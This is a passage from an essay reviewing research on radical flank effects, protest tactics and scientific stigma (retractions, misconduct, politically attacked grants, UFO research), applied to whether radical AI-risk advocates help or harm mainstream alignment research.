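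The combination of lawful campaigning and underground attacks worked for a while. The underground groups acted as "muscle" by disrupting the targeted businesses, and news coverage of their attacks made the threat seem larger. This gave companies a reason to concede to the lawful campaigners' demands. Later the same tactics led to arrests of organisers, tighter security at the targets and a loss of public support, and the campaign collapsed. Social Change Lab cites Ellefsen and Busher's 2020 study of the campaign as evidence that radical tactics can increase repression of movements.

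This is a single case, and Ellefsen had no similar campaign without an underground wing to compare it with. The sequence is still informative because the repression fell on the organisers of the whole campaign. A moderate faction can lose its people, venues and freedom to operate even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. In a research field, the equivalent would be a university refusing to host an alignment workshop for fear of trouble, or a company telling its staff not to discuss alignment in public.

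The early success would also be of little use to alignment. A business can give campaigners what they want by cancelling a contract, even if its managers disagree with them. Fear might similarly make a researcher drop a project, but it could not make anyone read a paper with interest or think of a better experiment, which is what alignment needs from mainstream researchers. The experience of laboratory scientists targeted by animal activists is separate evidence about how experts react.

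### Which came first

Almost all of these studies face the same difficulty, because the moderates' success or failure can affect the radicals as well as the other way round. Salman and colleagues reviewed 206 documents on how violence arises in movements, and the causes they describe would bias the evidence in opposite directions.

Some radical flanks form because a movement is growing. RezaeeDaryakenari analysed two large datasets of demonstrations and mass violence, one covering the world from 1945 to 2013, and found that moderate growth lowered the risk of violence but very rapid growth raised it, because the movement could no longer train and supervise its members. Morrow and Meadowcroft describe this happening in the English Defence League, a British anti-Islam group that recruited so indiscriminately that it filled up with football hooligans. When growth comes first, radicals appear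 while the moderates are doing well, so it is easy to credit the radicals with that success.

Growth can produce this illusion without any change in what members believe. Suppose that one member in a hundred is a militant. A movement of 1,000 people then has 10 militants, too few to attract much notice. If it grows to 20,000, it has 200, enough to found an organisation and get into the newspapers. Donations to the moderates will probably have risen over the same years because the movement has twenty times as many supporters. A graph of militant numbers and moderate funding would then appear to show a positive radical flank effect. Growth could also explain Haines's figures on civil rights funding.

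Other flanks form because a movement is stuck. Salman and colleagues report that factions split off when progress stalls or the state cracks down, and that leaders who compete for scarce money and recruits may turn to violence to stand out. The radicals then appear when the moderates are already failing, and are blamed for that failure. This could explain some of the lower turnout that Chenoweth and Schock found in campaigns with armed flanks. If some of the 106 campaigns were growing too fast and others were stuck, the two errors would partly cancel, and an average near zero would be weak evidence about the flanks' effects.

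Moderates can also influence how violent the radicals become. Jämte and colleagues examined 3,900 events organised by Sweden's radical left between 1997 and 2016 and found that violence was less likely when radicals and moderates organised a protest together. Moderates with enough standing to hold such a coalition together may also be the most likely to succeed. If so, movements with peaceful radicals would succeed more often even if the peacefulness contributed nothing.

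Researchers have found a few ways around the problem. Chenoweth and Schock chose four case studies in which the armed group either existed before the nonviolent campaign or emerged when participation was at its peak, so low turnout could not have created it. Wasow used rainfall, which changed the amount of rioting for reasons unrelated to politics. The M25 surveys covered such a short period that changes in support for Friends of the Earth are very unlikely to have caused the blockade, although activists often choose a moment when their issue is already in the news. The surest way is to decide at random who hears about the radicals, as Simpson and colleagues did in their experiment.

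## Controlled experiments on radical and moderate groups

Random assignment removes the doubt about the direction of cause and effect, but the experiments lack some realism. In most of them, participants read a short description of invented groups and gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

### The same moderates in different company

Simpson and colleagues ran one experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people and another on climate change with 1,656. Every participant read about two groups from the same movement. The second was a moderate group, described to everyone in the same words, so any systematic difference in how people rated it had to come from the group they had read about first. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate group was People Against Cruelty to Animals, whose members sang, chanted and made speeches outside factory farms and the headquarters of meat producers.

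Each person read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of that earlier group, which varied its agenda and tactics independently. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the human use of animal products. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers.

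The climate experiment followed the same plan. Depending on the version, a group named Climate Action Today wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Its tactics also varied, from marching peacefully to damaging company property and attacking employees' cars. In every version, the moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and trained local people. The researchers registered their main predictions for this experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

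Average support for the moderate group came out as follows:

| The other group's agenda and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Taking both agendas together, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate experiment. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread, puts the two on the same scale:

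*(5.25 − 5.01) ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.14*

*(73.15 − 69.31) ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14*

An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If we randomly picked one person who read about radical tactics and one who read about moderate tactics, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. If 5% of researchers liked alignment enough to start a project in it, and opinions followed a bell curve, raising everyone's opinion by 0.14 standard deviations would increase that share to about 6.6%.

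The radical groups lost much more support than the moderate groups gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, or about half a standard deviation. A movement whose radicals are also its best-known members could easily lose support overall.

### Radical claims

A radical agenda reduced a group's own support even more. Support for the animal rights group fell from 4.46 to 2.53, or about 1.1 standard deviations, when it wanted to end all use of animals. In each experiment, support for the moderate group was only about 0.02 standard deviations higher when the other group had a radical agenda, a difference well within what chance would produce. People did identify somewhat more with the moderate animal rights group when the other group had a radical agenda, but this didn't recur in the climate experiment. Simpson and colleagues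 concluded that tactics, not agendas, drive the effect on support for moderates.

Alignment's early radicals wrote essays and gave talks, so their closest match in the table is a radical agenda with moderate tactics. That combination made no reliable difference to the moderates. On this evidence, someone who forecasts extinction loses standing and doesn't make a more cautious colleague look better.

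The forecasts may not make that colleague look worse either, although Schwarz and Bless's work on categories suggested they might. Across both experiments, the plausible range for a radical agenda's effect on the moderates runs from a loss of roughly 0.05 standard deviations to a gain of roughly 0.09. That range excludes serious harm to the moderates, at least among members of the public who have just read a separate description of them.

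This result may not carry over to researchers, for several reasons. One is that the radical agendas were milder than the radical tactics. Participants in the climate experiment rated the radical agenda 26 points more radical than the moderate one, but the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate tactics. If each point of difference had the same effect for agendas as for tactics, the radical agenda should have produced a gain of about 0.08 standard deviations. The experiments provide some evidence against a gain that large but can't quite rule it out.

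Both radical agendas were also demands, so they resemble a call to halt AI development more than a forecast of extinction. Researchers do not appear to have published the same experiment with a prediction in place of the demand.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics mattered more than stated goals because the public trusts actions, such as blocking a road, more than mission statements, which may be little more than careful self-presentation. They limit this explanation to outsiders. Machine learning researchers are not outsiders when a group makes a claim about where machine learning is heading, and they may regard that claim as the most informative thing the group has said.

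When the same person makes an alarming forecast and writes a sober paper, a reviewer who knows about the forecast is judging the person who holds the radical agenda. The relevant figure may then be the loss of 1.1 standard deviations rather than the spillover of 0.02.

In the table, radical tactics helped the moderates less when the radicals' agenda was also radical. The gain shrank from 0.42 points to 0.05 in the animal rights experiment and from about 5.1 points to 2.6 in the climate experiment. Chance could explain both differences, but they point in the same direction. An activist who blocks a laboratory's entrance to demand a halt to AI combines radical tactics with a radical agenda, the pairing that helped the moderates least.

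### Two further studies and a failed replication

Dasch and colleagues varied only the groups' tactics. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two groups with the same demands. Both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or one was peaceful and the other violent. Including the all-violent version let the researchers measure how the presence of a moderate group affects a radical one, which wasn't possible in the earlier experiments.

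In one study, 485 people in Britain read about a university that had cut back on sustainable food at its events. A group called PlanetVeg demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. Some participants read that a second group, SuperGreens, was just as peaceful, while others read that it harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration where a security guard was injured. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations. Support for the violent SuperGreens was about as low when it appeared with PlanetVeg as when it appeared with another violent group.

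The other study found nearly the opposite. In it, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. The moderates gained only 0.16 standard deviations, which could be chance, while the radicals lost 0.54 compared with a movement in which everyone was violent. One possible reason, according to the researchers, is that the fracking article described the two groups as having split from a single movement over tactics, whereas the catering article mentioned no shared past. A common origin should weaken the contrast between the groups, and alignment's radicals and moderates often have one too.

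*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, December 2025) repeated the catering study at Stanford University with 127 Americans, leaving out the all-violent version. Participants recognised the violent group as radical, so the article had worked as intended. But support for the moderates differed by only 0.03 standard deviations between the two versions.

The result is evidence against an effect as large as 0.50, but it provides very little evidence about one of 0.14. With so few participants, the margin of error is about 0.35 standard deviations in either direction. Kane chose the sample size to detect the original effect, and a study that small would detect an effect of 0.14 only about one time in eight. A reliable test would require around 1,600 people, and recruiting that many machine learning researchers would be difficult.

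Kane suggests other explanations. The new sample had fewer women and fewer conservatives than the original, and most people ticked only one of the two correct answers when asked what each group had done, so they may not have read closely. The country was also different, and the British participants were unusually concerned about the environment, with only 6.8% scoring at or below the midpoint on a measure of that concern.

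Side by side, the gains for moderates look like this:

| Experiment | People compared | Gain in support for moderates (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
| University catering, Britain | 319 | 0.50 |
| Fracking | 305 | 0.16 |
| University catering, repeated in the United States | 127 | 0.03 |

Weighted by the number of people, the results average about 0.17. The catering study in Britain looks like the outlier, and future results will probably be closer to 0.14 than to 0.50.

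Dasch and colleagues also found signs that the effect depends on whether people already care about the cause. In the fracking study, sympathisers gave the moderates about half a point more support when the radicals were present, while less sympathetic people showed no change. This is suggestive at best, because the difference between sympathisers and the less sympathetic was within the range of chance. There is firmer evidence that sympathisers care more about violence as such. Their support for the second group was 2.2 points lower when it was violent, compared with 1.2 points lower among the less sympathetic.

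That would be discouraging for alignment, since the researchers it most needs to win over are lukewarm. Other findings are more encouraging. Simpson and colleagues saw the same effect among Republicans as among Democrats, although Republicans supported the moderates less to begin with. A 2021 study by Shuman and colleagues, which Dasch and colleagues cite, found that disruptive but nonviolent action was especially good at increasing resistant people's support for a movement's political goals. Likewise, a sceptical researcher might never apply to an alignment team but still come to accept that companies should test their models for deception.

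### Why the moderates gained

The cause of these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. The figures fit each step of the contrast account that Simpson and colleagues favour. In the climate experiment, ratings of how radical the moderates' tactics were fell from 19.14 to 14.94 out of 100, and identification with the moderates rose from 53.78 to 59.02. But the researchers measured these intermediate steps without varying them, so someone who had warmed to the moderates for another reason might then have rated their tactics as less radical.

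The British catering study gives a reason to doubt that violent groups help moderates by making them seem milder. PlanetVeg gained support when it appeared beside the violent SuperGreens, but participants also rated it as slightly more extreme there (2.32 compared with 2.08). In the fracking study, the moderates looked equally extreme whichever group they appeared beside. Dasch and colleagues favor group loyalty as the explanation for the gain: when people see two camps, they side with the one that behaves more like them.

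If the effect depends on taking sides, it may be weak among researchers. Members of the public who read about PlanetVeg and SuperGreens have only those two groups to choose from, but a machine learning researcher already belongs to a third, their own field, and can decline to side with either kind of critic.

Simpson and colleagues also found traces of guilt by association. When they adjusted for how much support people expected others to give the moderates, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. They interpreted this as a partial tendency to blame the moderates for the radicals' actions, which other reactions outweighed. Those other reactions might be too weak to outweigh this blame among researchers who believe their colleagues look down on alignment.

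The researchers presented the two groups in quick succession, which favours contrast, and included no opponent who might try to portray them as one. They point out that people who answer a question twice tend to stay near their first answer. Since everyone answered the same questions about both groups, this habit would have pulled the two groups' ratings together, so it can't have produced the contrast.

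These experiments also never tested moderates on their own. The moderate group was always paired with either another moderate group or a radical one, so the gain is relative to having a second moderate group. The experiments don't show whether moderates do better beside radicals than they would alone, which is the more natural question for alignment. If the people who predict extinction had never spoken up, there might have been no second group of moderate researchers in their place.

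### Support for a group and support for its cause

Researchers studied how extreme protest affects the protesters' own movement long before they studied its effects on neighbouring groups. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on the question. A Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of the research lists animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump among the movements, and defines extreme protest as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. Such protest made people identify less with the movement in every experiment. In five of the six, it also made them less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their politics.

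In the last three experiments, people saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, and then identified with it and supported it less. Feinberg and colleagues call this a dilemma because the same actions that reduce support are good at attracting attention and pressuring institutions. Activists may not notice the trade-off. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same research, found that self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected them to win popular support.

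Feinberg and Willer also worked on the experiments with two groups. Most of the apparent conflict between the two papers disappears when support for radicals is separated from support for moderates. Radicals lose support in both papers, and the later one also shows that a separate, moderate group can gain some.

The findings on support for the cause itself are harder to reconcile. Feinberg and colleagues found that radical tactics usually reduced it. Simpson and colleagues found that such tactics made no difference to whether people said they would eat less meat or support climate policies. One plausible reason is that everyone in the later experiments also read about a moderate group. Knowing of one lets people reject the radicals without rejecting the cause, which is harder when the radicals are all they have to judge it by.

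If that is right, how much harm alignment's radicals do among researchers depends on what else those researchers have seen of the field. A researcher whose office neighbour studies deception in language models resembles Simpson's participants, while one who knows alignment only from interviews about extinction resembles Feinberg's and is more likely to dismiss the whole subject. Moderates would then protect the field mainly by being visible, regardless of what they say about the radicals.

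The earlier version of the research also makes claims and tactics harder to separate, because it counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. Estimating a 10% chance of human extinction is making a claim, while calling AI engineers murderers is closer to a tactic, even though both are only words. The finding that a radical agenda doesn't affect moderates may therefore not apply to the angriest versions of the argument.

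Newer experiments on climate protest have also had mixed results on whether extreme tactics hurt the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers research by Nylund and colleagues, in which extreme protests reduced support for the movement but raised people's concern about the climate and their intentions to act. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, inspired by attacks on museums and blocked motorways in Europe, reports that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies as well as for the movement.

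Nylund's team plans to test whether people judge a protest by how much its target deserves it. Participants may not have blamed the fossil fuel company in the story for climate change, which would make an attack on it seem unfair. Machine learning researchers are unlikely to think they deserve to be targeted, so they may judge protests against their own work especially harshly.

### Blockades by groups people already know

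Using invented groups keeps an experiment clean but leaves out the effect of reputation, which matters in practice. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tested reactions to a realistic protest in Germany, where members of the climate group Last Generation had become notorious for gluing themselves to roads. In June 2023 they gave each participant one of three news stories about a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists either demonstrated in a park beside the ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver.

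The 1,698 participants rated their support for the activists' actions on a scale from 1 to 11. Support averaged 8.0 for the demonstration in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for the activists' demands was about the same in all three cases, as were feelings towards climate activists in general, towards Last Generation and towards Fridays for Future, the much more moderate movement of school strikers.

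This clear lack of spillover and the gains in the invented movements may both be right, though they are hard to reconcile. Germans had been reading about Last Generation for more than a year, and one more story could hardly change their picture of it. Among the people who read about the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked a street, evidently filling in the story from memory. Joly and colleagues suspect that their article was too weak to displace the images people already had.

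By 2026 most machine learning researchers already have their own impressions of AI risk, so they are probably more like these Germans than like people who have just heard of PlanetVeg. If so, a new blockade or an alarming interview may change little, for better or worse. The experiment can't show how the existing impressions formed or how they affected the moderates along the way. The surveys around Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade did find a gain for moderates in a real movement, though without random assignment.

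The sample limits the result somewhat, because the researchers recruited through social media and their own email lists and ended up with a group that was two-thirds male and further to the left than Germany as a whole. They found much the same pattern in most of the subgroups they checked, including drivers and right-wing voters. Green voters, the activists' natural allies, were an exception. They rated the activists' actions lower when a driver had attacked the blockade than when nobody had.

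### When radicals help and when they hurt

Chamberlain and Madsen systematically reviewed this literature in *Rebels With a Cause* (2025). Climate Matters, a University of Hamburg blog about climate communication, summarises their conclusions in *Study of the month* (2026). Radicals usually either strengthen or weaken moderates. Many studies find that they help, because moderate demands seem more reasonable and realistic when people also hear radical ones. Radicals who use violence are more likely to weaken moderates, and the backlash tends to spread to the moderates.

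According to the review, as Climate Matters describes it, moderates can benefit even if the public doesn't like the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and believe that their actions stay within moral bounds.

Findings of "no difference" may not be as rare as claimed. Joly's experiment, Kane's replication, and Chenoweth and Schock's comparison of 106 campaigns all found no difference. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so a review of published work will tend to overstate radicals' influence. Small studies add to this bias because they can reach statistical significance only when they happen to overestimate an effect.

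The conclusion about violence also conflicts with the experiments, in which moderates gained support when presented alongside groups that injured a guard or attacked people's cars. The most likely reason is that people learn about real violence through weeks of news coverage, while participants in an experiment read a sentence or two. A study by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, also covered by Climate Matters, found that German media usually linked Fridays for Future to its demands, but reported on Last Generation mainly in terms of extremism and crime. Right-wing populist outlets portrayed all climate protest as criminal. Their readers were getting the message that radicals and moderates are all the same, which the experiments left out.

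The review's emphasis on moral bounds also helps with the puzzle of claims and tactics, since different audiences draw those bounds in different places. Meyer suggests that in Germany, where the car is a "sacred cow", blocking a road may offend people as much as violence does elsewhere. Scientists have a strong norm against stating a conclusion more confidently than the evidence allows. A confident forecast of extinction with no derivation behind it could therefore offend a machine learning researcher as much as a blocked motorway offends a driver. If so, classifying alignment's radicals based on the experiments on the public would put them in the wrong row of the table.

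## How scientists respond to tainted topics and colleagues

Scientists leave better records of their behaviour than the public does, because their papers list the work they draw on. When researchers stop citing a colleague or abandon a topic, the change appears in citation databases even if they would not admit it in a survey. Most studies of these records concern misconduct in biomedicine, because a fraud usually becomes public on a known date and economists can compare the years before and after. Alignment acquired most of its embarrassing associations gradually, so their effect is much harder to measure.

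A researcher may back away from a tainted topic because of information or stigma. Information gives the researcher a reason to doubt the work. For example, someone who learns that a prominent result was fake has good reason to suspect that related results are unreliable too. With stigma, the researcher thinks no worse of the work but worries about how it will look to colleagues. In the career calculation from the first section, information lowers the chance of good work, while stigma raises the chance of a bad reputation. Good experiments can win back people who doubted the work, but they do much less to win back people who always liked it and stayed away because of their colleagues.

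### Papers on the same topic as a retracted one

A journal retracts a paper by withdrawing it from the scientific literature, often because of fraud or a serious mistake. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retractions in the life sciences to find out what happened to other papers on the same topic. They identified those papers through keywords that professional indexers assign, and left out any with a shared author, so the remaining authors had worked on the same subject but not on the retracted paper itself.

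Citations to most papers dwindle with age, so a fall after a retraction proves nothing by itself. The researchers therefore compared each paper with the ones immediately before and after it in the same issue of the same journal. Suppose that a paper on the tainted topic drew 10 citations a year before the retraction and 7.5 afterwards, while its neighbour went from 10 to 8. The neighbour suggests that the paper would have kept 80% of its citations anyway. It kept 75%, so the loss due to the retraction is

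*1 − (0.75 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 6%.*

This reasoning works only if the two papers would otherwise have followed the same path. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that their paths differed in the years before the retraction, so it's unlikely that the tainted topics were already in decline. The actual results were:

| What the researchers measured | Change after the retraction |
|---|---|
| Citations to the retracted paper itself | −69% |
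| Citations to other papers on the topic | −6% |
| … when the retracted results were still valid | no clear change |
| … when the retracted results were in doubt | −9% |
| … when the retracted results were invalid | −6% |
| New papers on the topic (invalid results only) | −27% |
| Research grants on the topic (invalid results only) | −68% |

Researchers can cite an old paper at little risk, but starting work on a topic ties their own name to it. The number of new papers fell by much more than citations did, and part of the drop in citations must reflect that there were fewer new papers to cite the old ones. A scandal in alignment could likewise drive newcomers to other topics while citations to existing work fall only slightly.

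The figure for grants is probably exaggerated. It covers only grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that led to a paper on the topic within three years, so any drop in papers automatically lowers the number of grants counted. The topics were also small, averaging about four new papers and one grant a year.

Existing papers' citation losses kept growing for years, with no sign of recovery. Topics with many recent papers lost about 14% of their citations, compared with 3% for other topics. Azoulay and colleagues link this difference to competition among researchers, though researchers in a busy area may also have more neighbouring topics to move to. Under either explanation, a tainted topic would fare badly in machine learning, which is a busy field.

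Older papers that the retracted paper had cited received about 6% more citations after the retraction. Individual politicians also benefited from a scandal in Schwarz and Bless's experiment, but the papers more likely gained for a practical reason, because researchers who stayed on the topic needed earlier work to build on and these papers were still considered sound.

### Fraud and honest mistakes

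Two results in the same study point towards stigma. Among retractions that left the results invalid, related papers lost about 8% of their citations if the retraction was for fraud, but had no measurable loss if it was for an honest mistake. Both kinds of retraction leave the same sort of gap in the literature, so it's odd that only fraud drove people away. However, the difference is only barely statistically significant, and fraud can give scientists reasons to doubt related work that an honest mistake, such as a contaminated sample, does not. If one group had to fake its success, perhaps nobody can succeed honestly, or perhaps others working on the topic have cheated too.

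The other result compares universities with companies. Academics and company scientists both cut their citations to the retracted paper by about 73%. Academic citations to other papers on the topic fell by about 5%, while company citations hardly changed. Azoulay and colleagues reason that company scientists care more about whether a product will work than about their standing among academics. If the topic had lost its promise, company citations should have fallen too.

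Companies do more applied research, which could explain the difference instead. To check, the researchers looked separately at papers that no patent had cited, which were over 90% of the total and presumably further from any product. The difference between academics and companies remained among these papers, which makes the stigma explanation more plausible. The researchers acknowledge, though, that they cannot measure how much of the loss came from stigma and how much from learning.

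A third result, which they emphasize less, suggests however that shame by association is not enough to drive researchers out of a field. Retractions for plagiarism or duplicate publication, which usually leave the findings intact, did the topic no harm, even though plagiarism is shameful. Perhaps too few people noticed these retractions.

Each explanation has a famous example. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and his colleagues falsely claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the fraud was exposed, researchers avoided everything connected with the paper, and South Korea cut its investment in stem cells for five years. In 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims pointed to a useful method, so researchers had been avoiding good work. In the other case, Jan-Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs faked spectacular results with transistors made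 from organic materials. Later attempts suggested that nobody could get the effect from those materials and that the physicists who left the topic were right to do so.

If this carries over to machine learning, company researchers would mind alignment's reputation less than professors do, at least where alignment work improves a product. Much alignment research is done at companies, but this is only weak evidence that stigma matters less there, because companies also have the models, the money and an immediate need for the results.

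### Former collaborators

Stigma can also spread from one scientist to another. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens (2019) examined 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity found a scientist guilty of misconduct between 1993 and 2008. They traced 856 people who had published with the guilty scientist in the previous five years but had no part in the work under investigation, and they excluded papers written with that scientist. The comparison group was 1,149 past collaborators of scientists with similar grants.

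After the verdict, the innocent collaborators received 8% to 9% fewer citations per paper than expected from the comparison group, although they kept publishing as much as before. The guilty scientists' citations fell by 39% to 48% in the main analyses.

The evidence for causation is weaker here than in the study of retractions, because the collaborators' citations dropped a year before the verdict became public. Hussinger and Pellens suspect that rumours had spread during the investigation, which is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if the collaborators' work had been declining for some other reason. A second way of counting citations also showed a clear loss only when each scientist was compared with their own earlier record.

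Hussinger and Pellens call the loss stigma by "mere association", since the collaborators could not have known what their colleague would later turn out to have done. But readers who want to avoid bad papers might react in the same way. Suppose that readers think 5% of papers in a field are unreliable, and that a paper's citations depend on how likely they think it is to be sound. If news of the fraud raises their estimate for a former collaborator's papers to 13%, the share they trust falls from 95% to 87%:

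*(0.95 − 0.87) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 8%.*

An increase from 5% to 13% isn't absurd for someone who may have picked up habits in a careless laboratory, so the size of the loss doesn't show whether information or stigma caused it. Collaborators lost about as much whether the fraud had affected one paper or several, which hints at stigma, because readers who were carefully weighing evidence should have reacted more strongly to a larger fraud. Hussinger and Pellens point out that all their cases were serious, which could hide such a difference.

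The loss fell almost entirely on people without an established reputation. The least-cited quarter of collaborators lost 34% of their citations, the next quarter 20% and the third 11%, while the most-cited quarter had no clear loss. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study by Jin and colleagues that found a similar pattern among people who had co-authored a retracted paper. Citations to their other work hardly changed for the most eminent tenth but fell for everyone else. Readers already know what a famous scientist can do, so they rely less on association to judge one. A well-known professor could therefore take up alignment and conclude from experience that the stigma is imaginary, even though it still harms the professor's students.

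Allegations of sexual misconduct allow a cleaner test of stigma because they don't make a scientist's earlier experiments less sound. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct*, a post on a research blog, summarises a study of 210 scientists at American universities who faced such allegations publicly between 1998 and 2019. The researchers looked only at papers from before the allegations and compared them with others in the same journal issues. Citations to the accused scientists' papers fell, and doubts about quality are a poor explanation. Some scientists probably wanted to punish the accused, and others wanted to protect themselves. Close co-authors, especially men, cut their citations the most, which fits a fear of guilt by association.

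Alignment's unpopular allies resemble this case more than scientific fraud, because disliking an ally is usually no reason to doubt the experiments. The connection does justify doubt when it could have affected the work. If the people who fund a study, choose its question and review it all expect AI to be dangerous, an outsider may reasonably wonder whether anyone looked hard for mistakes in an alarming result. Releasing the code and data would address that doubt, but it would not win over a reader who simply dislikes the donor.

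Most alignment researchers are only indirectly connected to whatever people object to, so they should lose less than the scientists who were accused of wrongdoing themselves. Papers that shared only a topic with a retracted paper lost about a tenth as much as the retracted paper did.

### Grants under political attack

Misconduct studies record how scientists respond to other people's tainted work. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) asked scientists what they did when their own work became controversial.

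In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed defunding five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants by 157 researchers, apparently by mistake. A conservative Christian lobbying group had compiled the list, and most of the grants on it concerned sex, drug use or other behaviour related to HIV. The NIH reviewed every grant, found them all scientifically sound and withdrew no funding.

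Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and then surveyed all 162 involved, of whom 82 replied. About half of them (51%) had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of grant applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had recast their studies to avoid sensitive groups, and 17% had dropped a study or decided not to renew one. Four people had changed jobs or careers because of the controversy, including one who moved abroad and one who left academic research.

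The NIH had just certified that the science was good, so weak evidence can't explain these reactions. The researchers were more worried about getting their next grant than about their colleagues' opinions. Although 55% thought the political climate had made the NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, only 34% thought their own chances had suffered. Kempner attributes this difference to their belief that changing the wording would protect them.

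About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety or anger. Some of those who felt proud said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the research, but they also censored themselves.

Kempner does not claim that the controversy caused all this. The participants relied on memory, and there was no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply, although fear also kept some away, including three who declined because they thought someone might subpoena the data.

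Researchers who disguised their work outnumbered those who changed it by about two to one. They already had projects, staff and expertise in the area, so changing a title was much easier than starting again. A machine learning researcher who has never worked on alignment has no such commitments and can choose another topic. Someone already doing the work under an older name, such as robustness, can keep that name. Kempner found that relabelling made it hard to check whether funding for sex research had fallen, because a search for the old keywords would miss the renamed grants. Counts of papers that mention alignment likewise miss work done under other names, and newcomers who search for the word will miss some of the people they would most like to find.

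### Curiosity about unidentified aerial phenomena

Unidentified flying objects, which the US government now calls unidentified anomalous phenomena, embarrass academics more reliably than most topics. Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell emailed nearly 40,000 faculty members in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities to ask about them. According to the University of Virginia's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They've Had Strange Sightings* (2023), 1,549 people replied. One warned the researchers that "Tenure might be tricky for you".

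Most academics surveyed about unidentified aerial phenomena thought academic involvement in research on the topic was important despite its reputation, but far fewer wanted to do the research themselves. The publisher's summary, *Unidentified aerial phenomena observations reported by almost one fifth of academic survey respondents* (2023), reports that 64% considered such involvement very important or essential. Scimex's *Is it time for scientists to look closer at mysterious things in the sky?* reports that 37% had any interest in conducting the research.

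Most academics think cancer research is important but have no wish to do it, so the gap between 64% and 37% can't be treated as the size of the stigma. A fair estimate would need the same two questions about a respectable topic equally far from people's own expertise. Both figures are also probably higher than they would be among faculty as a whole, because fewer than 4% of those contacted replied and curious people were surely more likely to open the email.

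The respondents also said they would be more willing to take part if people they considered reputable in their own field did. This is probably the most useful finding for alignment, though it fits both explanations. A respected colleague's participation makes the topic safer for one's career and also gives a reason to think the topic has merit.

Weak evidence contributes to this stigma. Sightings are brief and distant, and nobody can repeat them. A NASA panel that reported in the same month as the survey named poor data and negative attitudes as the two main obstacles to learning more. Scientists avoid the topic because the data are bad, which keeps the data from improving.

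Academics who keep quiet about controversial interests have reason to be cautious. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a research review, cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9% to 25% of academics, and 43% of doctoral students, supported campaigns to dismiss colleagues who report controversial findings. The main concern behind such censorship was harm, and few people would call a forecast of extinction harmful in the way they might a finding about race or sex. Still, a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic is surrounded by other doctoral students, who may be the least tolerant group in the university.

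### Scientists as the targets of activists

The radical flank of the animal rights movement has targeted biomedical researchers who experiment on animals, and the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences is the best-known example. In January 2011 the journal *Nature* invited about 20,000 biologists to take part in a poll, and 980 replied (Cressey, 2011, *Animal research*). Of the 689 respondents who used animals, about a quarter had been harmed by activists or knew someone who had.

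The poll asked separately about researchers' own ethical doubts and about the activists, and whether either had affected their work:

| Researchers | Number | Changed or chose their research as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Used animals and had had misgivings | 107 | 50% |
| Used animals and had been affected by activists, or knew someone who had | 169 | 15% |
| Did not use animals and had ethical concerns | 179 | 47% |
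| Did not use animals and had been affected by activists, or knew someone who had | 59 | 8% |

Researchers' own doubts led to changes far more often than activists did. The comparison may overstate the difference a little, because merely knowing someone who had trouble with activists is a mild experience, and scientists who had given up research altogether were unlikely to be on the mailing list. Some of the doubts may also have begun with an activist's argument that the researcher later forgot. Even so, the figures suggest that persuasion is more likely than fear to get machine learning researchers to take up alignment.

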